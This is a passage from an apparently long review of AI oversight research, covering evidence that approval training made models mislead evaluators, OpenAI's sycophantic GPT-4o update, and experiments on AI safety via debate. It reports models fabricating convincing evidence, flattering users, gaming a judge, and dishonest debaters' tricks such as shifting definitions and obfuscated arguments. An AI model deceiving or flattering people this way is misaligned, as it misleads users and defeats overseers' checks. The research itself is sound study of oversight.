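The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes, so the extra mistakes did not come from less effort.

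Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, give good reasons to be careful about treating these figures as strong evidence that training on approval teaches a model to persuade. They set out to build on the experiment and found that the reward models in the reading task had never seen the story that the question was about. The language model saw only a short opening passage, which in roughly 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Neither could learn to favour true answers, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

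Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general chatbot preferences, using the full stories and a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They point out that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but did not test how much this mattered.

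Wen's human results are still valid measurements of those particular models, whose wrong answers did become more convincing. But they no longer support the claim that this happens under ordinary training, because a company would normally let its reward model see the material it is grading. The flawed setup is closer to training in which the source of the reward cannot check the answer and rewards whatever sounds right. Alignment researchers worry about this happening with very capable systems, so the experiment may be more relevant to the future than to the practice it set out to examine. The comparison is crude, though, because the reward model was never shown the story, whereas the concern is about judges who can see the material but cannot follow it.

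### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest failure in a widely used product was OpenAI's own update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The updated model flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

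OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It wrote that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

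OpenAI's testing did not stop the release of the sycophantic version. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

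More ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the ratings were part of it. A chatbot's reply may be pleasant to read and still do harm days later, when someone acts on it. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they distinguish this from training on the judgements of paid annotators, who follow instructions and have no personal stake in the answer. The GPT-4o episode is strong evidence about optimising for users' approval but much weaker evidence about training on annotators' judgements.

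### Preference training in 2026

Preference learning is now an ordinary part of building a language model, though it is usually combined with other training methods. In OpenAI's 2025 account, a model first learns to imitate good answers, then goes through reinforcement learning with many reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and what users like. Some developers have replaced part of the human labelling. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, reports that direct preference optimisation has become a standard alternative to the full procedure with a reward model among models whose weights anyone can download.

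With so many ingredients, it is difficult to say which one produces a given behaviour. Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preferences, and there is some evidence for this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic preference data by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a bias in people's comparisons of answers can skew the reward and then the model's behaviour.

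Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the usual explanation that preference training makes models sycophantic. They took three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. The largest late increase came after the preference stage, when OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during training on rewards that a program can verify.

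Yang and colleagues' study is the best evidence so far on when sycophancy appears in training, and it counts against treating preferences as the main cause in the models they tested. Those models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and weren't trained on thumbs-up ratings from millions of users, so the result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. OpenAI also says that existing models write some of the answers its new models imitate. If other developers do the same, a new model could learn by imitation habits that an older model picked up from human preferences, and Yang and colleagues would attribute those habits to the earlier imitation stage.

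### Two readings of the backflip's success

On a favourable reading, the backflip was early evidence for a method that hundreds of millions of people now use indirectly. Someone who watched it in 2017 and concluded that a machine could learn a goal from comparisons, without anyone writing the goal down, would have been right about language models. The main weaknesses of the early version also proved manageable. Collecting fresh comparisons in batches addressed the Pong agent's problem, and the drift penalty stopped models from collapsing into nonsense.

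It is less certain how well the backflip predicted that preference learning would work on language models. The method needed models that could already write, and these did not exist in 2017. Several people who had worked on the robot spent the following years making the method work on text, so their demonstration may have helped cause the later success that it appears to have predicted.

The less favourable reading is that the backflip did not test the case its authors cared about most, which was tasks where people can't easily evaluate the result. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in such tasks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Success with customers' everyday requests did not test this case either, because people could judge the responses to most of those requests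 reasonably well.

Both readings are correct, but they concern different claims. The backflip has held up very well as a forecast of whether preference learning would be useful, but it gave almost no information about judges who can be fooled. The robot hand was the better forecast of that problem, since the copied summaries and the flattering chatbot also won approval by only looking like what people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues regarded preference learning as a building block for methods that would help such judges, including debate.

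## What did the digit-guessing debate game show?

In preference learning, a person who overlooks a flaw rewards it. Debate is meant to reduce this risk by adding a second AI system that benefits from pointing the flaw out. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, neither has a reason to hide the other's mistakes.

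"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but can weigh them once they come up. The debate ends when one side can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind. A strong debater raises only the points most likely to decide the matter, so the debate doesn't have to cover beaches or flight times.

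The debates are mainly for training, and a trained system can answer without a debate. Preference learning still has a role, because a reward model trained on people's verdicts could judge most of the debates and save human time.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, because a lie gives the opponent an easy way to win. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

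### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can solve problems in the class P on its own. If someone gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also handle problems in the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Irving and colleagues compare checking a proposed solution to preference learning.

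With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the same program can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer could solve with limited memory, even if it took an astronomically long time.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again challenges the second count, and Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges the claim about 15–16, so Alice has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

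The judge only had to check some addition and test a single number. Alice can choose where to hide the error, but she can't remove it. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a false count of the primes up to a billion would come down to one number after about 30 rounds.

But Bob has to know which half contains the error, and for a very large range he might have to count the primes himself. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identified this as a general weakness of the original theory, which assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponential number of steps. They designed new forms of debate in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more.

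The argument also needs a judge who never makes a mistake and a question that breaks down neatly into parts. Counting questions break down this way because the counts for two halves add up to the total. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether the approach would work when a judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence together, and they described their complexity results only as analogies.

### Six pixels and a frozen judge

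The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Each judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. The judge trained on six pixels was right 59.4% of the time, and the one trained on four was right 48.2% of the time. The researchers did not train the judges any further during the debates.

In each game, both players saw the whole image. The researchers assigned one player to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Each player declared a digit, and then they took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that gave a false impression. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it considered more likely, and the player who had declared that digit won.

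OpenAI describes a game in which the picture shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6. The honest player responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge correctly chooses 5.

A search program chose every move for both players, so neither had to learn how to debate. It simulated 10,000 continuations of the game before each move and checked exactly how the judge would respond, which made the players close to perfect. For each picture, the researchers tried all nine possible wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest player still won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

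Assigning the roles in advance was a reasonable simplification. In the full proposal, the systems choose their own answers, and if an honest system can beat every lie, each should choose the truth. But the experiment didn't test whether systems would learn this through training. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both systems become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one goes back to lying and starts winning.

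Another group later rebuilt the game and got similar results. They also trained a digit classifier without showing it the correct labels, by reinforcing its answers only when they won a debate. Training was stable, and the classifier became more accurate than the honest player's win rate would suggest. This is encouraging evidence about training with debate, although the judge had learned from correctly labelled digits.

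### Making the liar commit

The main results depend heavily on the rule that the liar must name a digit before the first pixel is revealed. Irving and colleagues also ran the game without this rule. In that version, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
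|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The commitment rule accounts for about half of the improvement over random pixels in the six-pixel game and more than two-thirds in the four-pixel game. The order of play also mattered, because the second player can respond to the first. In the four-pixel game without commitment, an honest player who went first won only 51.0% of the time, barely more often than the judge guessed correctly from random pixels.

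Commitment helps because the honest player knows which digit to rule out and can choose pixels accordingly. Having the judge choose between two digits instead of ten would not help by itself, because the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. If the revealed pixels were the same in every game, the correct digit would beat all nine only when it was already the judge's first choice out of ten, so the versions with and without commitment would give the same score.

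Under the original proposal, debaters commit to an answer and lose if they switch, so the higher figures are the right ones for judging it. This rule is easy to enforce when the answer is a digit, but it would probably be harder to enforce when the answer is in ordinary language, because a debater can reinterpret the words as the debate goes on.

Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not counter a false claim of 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would be white.

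### What the comparison with random pixels leaves out

The experiment showed that a judge does better with pixels chosen by two opponents than with random ones, but not that the judge needed both opponents. OpenAI's explanation was that a picture probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. If so, pixels chosen by a single adviser might also be better evidence than random ones.

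A useful baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer with no opponent, and the judge doesn't know whether the answer is right. If judges do just as well with a consultant as with a debate, the opponent isn't helping them. Irving and colleagues didn't include this comparison, though it later became common in debate research.

The judge had also been trained on random pixels, so it treated the pixels the debaters selected as if they had turned up by chance. A human judge could be more suspicious. Irving and colleagues had a good reason not to train the judge during the debates, since that would have required knowing the correct answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

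The digit game also differs from the PSPACE argument because it uses information asymmetry as a stand-in for superior ability. Its judge has enough time but can't see the picture, whereas the judge in the prime-counting example has the whole question but too little time to work out the answer. The dispute over the primes narrows to one claim the judge can check, but in the digit game the pixels accumulate and the judge guesses based on all of them. The result is therefore weak evidence for the PSPACE argument, and better evidence for the simpler idea that the truth has an advantage when both sides can present only true facts.

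Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied that idea mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They analysed "feature debates", a generalised version of the digit game in which players take turns revealing facts about the world. They proved that the truth wins if each player has at least as many turns as there are facts that determine the answer, because an honest player can then reveal all of them. With fewer turns, the judge can end up far from the truth. Many questions people would want to settle by debate probably depend on more facts than a judge has time to hear.

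Debaters in the digit game could not misreport a pixel, whereas debaters in the real world can make false statements that are hard to check. The judge in the game was also a neural network, with no emotions to exploit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described the digit results as promising, but asked whether truth would still have the advantage where facts are not easy to check, and whether people could judge accurately when the debaters were better than they were at persuasion and deception.

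*Inference only debate experiments using math problems* lists three studies from 2023 and 2024 that kept the information gap between debaters and judges but had language models argue in words. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read.

### Cat or dog?

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, but the only evidence guaranteed to be true is the single pixel each can reveal.

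Revealing a single pixel can settle a debate about what an image shows. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he effectively concedes the point. In OpenAI's example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob can't deny the colour, so he claims that it is a blade of grass next to a dog. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it.

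The researchers played the game informally and found that the honest player usually won, but they did not report the number of games or the win rate. They also usually limited how quickly the judge could ask questions, because people have difficulty inventing a detailed lie on the spot.

The difficulty of inventing a consistent lie could explain much of the honest players' success. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up to the debate proposal, points out that a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. An honest player only has to describe the photograph, while a liar has to make up a consistent alternative. An AI system might not find this difficult, so the honest player's advantage might disappear. The paper concludes that a full version of the experiment would need more careful design.

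A single pixel also can't settle every dispute. One person who played several rounds found it almost impossible to prove that a cat had whiskers by revealing one pixel. The same player once won an argument by knowing that dogs can't have a tortoiseshell coat, and worried that a judge who didn't know this could be fooled by a confident but false claim about coat colours.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs but doubt that it would for complex moral questions. They were particularly concerned that people might reject a good argument because it contradicts what they already believe. Debate might also produce weaker systems than other training methods, since it takes extra computing and some of a system's capacity might go towards arguing. They also conceded that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous.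 They proposed testing some of these concerns in debates between people, with experts arguing before judges who lacked their knowledge.

### A rerun with stronger comparisons

In August 2026, an online forum post described a new version of the digit game that addressed several gaps in the original. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four of them. They used six datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs, and an altered version of each that removed simple statistical differences between the classes.

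This time the players weren't assigned to be honest or dishonest. In consultancy, a single adviser chose an answer and the four cells most convincing to the judge. In debate, the adviser chose an answer and half the cells, and an opponent chose the other half to make the judge doubt that answer. The main measure was how often the adviser's answer was correct.

The researchers first used a frozen judge that had learned from random cells, as in 2018. They compared debate with consultancy and also with an adviser that had no skill in choosing evidence. This unskilled adviser gave whichever answer the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. The results with otherwise perfect play were:

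| Images | Judge with one random set of cells | Average over all sets | Consultancy | Debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

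Debate clearly beat consultancy on all six datasets. A skilled consultant could find unusual combinations of cells that made the frozen judge confident in a wrong answer. As the consultant got better at choosing evidence, its answers became less accurate on every dataset. This is a form of reward hacking, and an opponent that controlled half of the cells largely prevented it.

But debate was hardly better than averaging. With perfect play, it was ahead on three datasets and behind on the other three. Even at the skill level where debate did best, it beat the average by less than three percentage points on every dataset. A judge limited to four cells can't calculate this average, because that requires the whole image, but an adviser can do it without an opponent. The researchers concluded that the opponent mostly kept the adviser from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and added little through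 the mechanism that the PSPACE argument describes.

They then trained new judges on the evidence each method produced, so the judges could learn how the players behaved. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. When the judges could see which answers the players had proposed, the consultant was right 94.4% of the time on the original digits, compared with 94.1% for the best version of debate. On the altered clothing images, the best version of debate was slightly ahead, 76.2% to 75.5%.

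These judges had mostly learned to believe the adviser while penalising lies that the visible cells exposed. Hiding which player had revealed which cell made little difference, which suggests that the judges weren't using the structure of the debate much. Four-turn debates also did worse than two-turn debates, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

The rerun is good evidence that the original comparison with random pixels made debate look more distinctive than it was, but much weaker evidence about debate in general. The judges were small image-recognition networks, and the images were a favourable case for averaging, since even random cells give some information about what a picture shows. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The judges also learned from correct answers, which wouldn't be available for the questions that debate is meant to settle. The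 researchers accepted that this was unrealistic, but wanted to know whether debate would still help once the judge was no longer easy to exploit.

They left open whether larger judges, more complex images or arguments in words would give debate an advantage. They suggested that debate might help most when the judge has all the evidence but can't do enough reasoning, as in the prime-counting example. As a first step, they let players attach a one-bit signal to each cell they revealed. The players used the signals, but accuracy hardly changed.

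Handwritten digits are still a convenient first test for ideas of this kind. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) proposes a way to get AI systems to provide only the information that matters to a decision. One system selects the information, and a second is rewarded if adding more would change the decision. In the first experiment, models choose which pixels of a digit to show a judge. In a later, more practical task, language models choose a small set of tests that help a weaker judge decide which of two pieces of code is better.

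## What happened when people debated hard questions?

OpenAI tested debate with people in 2019 and 2020, in a project led by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. People who knew some physics debated in front of judges who didn't. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains the reasoning with the example of a hired physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy or wrong ones. An AI system that knew more physics than its judge would have the same incentive. Rules that keep human experts honest might therefore also work in training AI, and if nobody can find such rules for people, training AI will probably be difficult too.

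The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

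At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had no help and workers who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on them.

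Barnes and colleagues then gave up the statistical comparison. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline would not show. The 90% target was also quicker to check, so they could revise the rules more often. Their account describes the failures in detail but doesn't count them, so it is better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how often they do.

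### How dishonest debaters got away with it

In theory, an honest debater wins by steering the debate towards the flaw in the opponent's argument. In free-text debates, the opponent could refuse to discuss that flaw. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for a definition and added a new question to take control of the conversation.

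The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters make an argument of two to four short claims and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and this continues until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

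Dishonest debaters also benefited from controlling how the judge saw the problem. They could break it down in a misleading way while making only true claims about the pieces, which left the honest debater criticising their account instead of presenting a better one. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time, and required each to make a positive case as well as attack the other's. By the end of 2020, the team also let debaters dispute, in any round, which answer was better given everything said in that round. This let the honest debater explain why a set of true claims was misleading.

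The new structure made ambiguity more of a problem, because debaters had only 250 characters to define unfamiliar concepts. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, "the iceberg" sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the ice is just taking up space that the air used to fill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

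To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

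A person can't be copied partway through a debate and questioned later, so the team proposed two substitutes. The debaters could return to an earlier point whenever an answer surprised the questioner, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination also expands the class of problems that perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

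### "The easiest thing that should work but doesn't"

Barnes and colleagues chose their questions just as deliberately. In general, they looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. The experimenters had to understand the physics well enough to see which claims were false. They also wanted each question to have only one right answer, no simple knock-down argument for that answer, and little formal mathematics. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed what the toy does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a good explanation for it.

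This is the reverse of how researchers usually choose a showcase task. The backflip and the digit game were simple tasks on which a method succeeded, so they didn't show how much harder a task could get before the method failed. A failure on a simple task is easier to interpret. If debate fails on a question about melting ice that both debaters understand, the rules are probably at fault, and the same fault is likely to affect harder questions. If debate fails on a question at the frontier of physics, the debaters may have been confused, or there may be no agreed answer.

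The team was looking for questions on which debate failed, so the failures it found are a poor guide to how debate would do on ordinary questions. Success would also have been limited evidence. In 2021 Barnes told Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety, that human trials were unlikely to provide strong assurance that a set of rules would be safe for training powerful systems. A more capable AI system could presumably break any rules that people can, and it might also break others by finding a strategy that no person thought of.

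### Flaws that neither side can find

The team found one problem that it couldn't fix with a new rule. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither knows where.

Their simplified example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found those primes, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding them. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself, and it goes as follows:

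1. The honest debater says that it does, and gives a proof that the quick test is reliable.
2. The dishonest debater says that it doesn't, and splits this into two claims: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none above it. (Nobody needs to look beyond the square root, because any larger factor has a partner below it.) The dishonest debater picks X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false.
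3. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to know which, and so has to guess.
4. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range again, and the honest debater has to guess again.
5. Eventually the range is small enough for the judge to check. It almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is wrong but can't say where. Bob won the debate about counting primes because he knew which half of each count was wrong, but here the honest debater doesn't know where the dishonest argument fails.

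Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could probably convince a judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about their physics questions, where honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike. Barnes argued both sides of one puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both jets had to travel equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

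Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe for constructing such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each point by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, an argument has 1,024 parts. If only one is false, checking a hundred at random would find it about one time in ten. As far as the team could tell, a debater could construct an argument like this for every physics question the team was studying.

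Honest arguments can be long and depend on every step being right, so a judge who distrusted all arguments of this form would distrust some honest ones. The team wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

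This undermined one of the main hopes behind the 2018 theory. The PSPACE result assumed unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real systems to have. But the team had hoped that capable debaters could navigate an argument far too large to write down, so that a judge could trust all of it after seeing a small part. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. In complexity terms, debate falls from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. Irving and colleagues had compared NP to preference learning, so by their analogy debate would lose most of its theoretical advantage over preference learning.

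Irving and others had recognised years earlier that such arguments were possible in theory. The team now found that people could construct them in ordinary language, often without much difficulty. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the team hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, and dishonest debaters already had easier tricks in free-text debates.

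### Prover-estimator debate

One solution is to make debaters write out the full argument in a form that a person could check, as in the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. But this gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge and debaters need to examine only a small part of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a way to keep this advantage.

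In their version, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a human judges whether the subclaim is true. Alice gains points if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she was wrong. The larger the error, the more points she gains or loses.

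Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts that a judge can check. One part is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which, so Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" is no better. Alice benefited under the earlier rules when nobody could find the flaw, but now Bob only has to give reasonable probabilities for where it is.

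It is harder to make sure that an honest Alice can still win. She has to know whether each subclaim is true, and her argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't produce a large error about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

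Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore make the conclusion certain to flip, so ρ is 4. If a proof has 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could have the same effect, so ρ is 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug and a million for the proof.

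If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true answer, she can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones, and rejecting both is safer. The guarantee holds only on average across many questions, so judges can still get individual questions wrong. Bob's effort can be comparable to Alice's only if each round has few subclaims, because the bound on his effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. Three researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an early preprint, and later joined as co-authors.

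Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that they haven't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In a comment on their post, Barnes called the technical work impressive but didn't think it should substantially change views about whether obfuscation is a problem. The 2020 challenge was to tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones, and Barnes didn't think the new method solved the original examples. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested that the work should still significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. Both have a point, since the method makes it much harder to benefit from an obfuscated lie but gives up on some true answers to do so. Irving added that the method requires Bob to know what Alice knows, which might not be the case if Alice were a stronger model.

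A month before prover-estimator debate was introduced, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things still needed to make debate work. The first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate provides little evidence about whether it is that solution. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. They kept the debates short and didn't include deliberately hidden flaws, so they don't regard the failure as a refutation of the theory.

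### Debates about short stories

Researchers at New York University tested debate on reading comprehension instead of physics. They used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. OpenAI's team had tried a similar task, in which judges saw only quotations from a text, but chose physics partly because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

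For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories, supporting each argument with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers while looking at the story. Some tasks showed them only the story, some added both sides' quotations, and some added both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said they distrusted and ignored the arguments.

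The writers hadn't responded to each other, so this was hardly a debate. A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Again, judges did no better with the arguments than with the quotations alone. The researchers suspected that part of the difficulty came from questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, where a writer could make a reasonable case for either answer.

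In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) didn't let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the adviser had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. The study covered 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people.

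| Study | Judge's access to the story | Comparison | Correct in comparison | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Both sides' quotations, no arguments | 72–74% | 68–72% |
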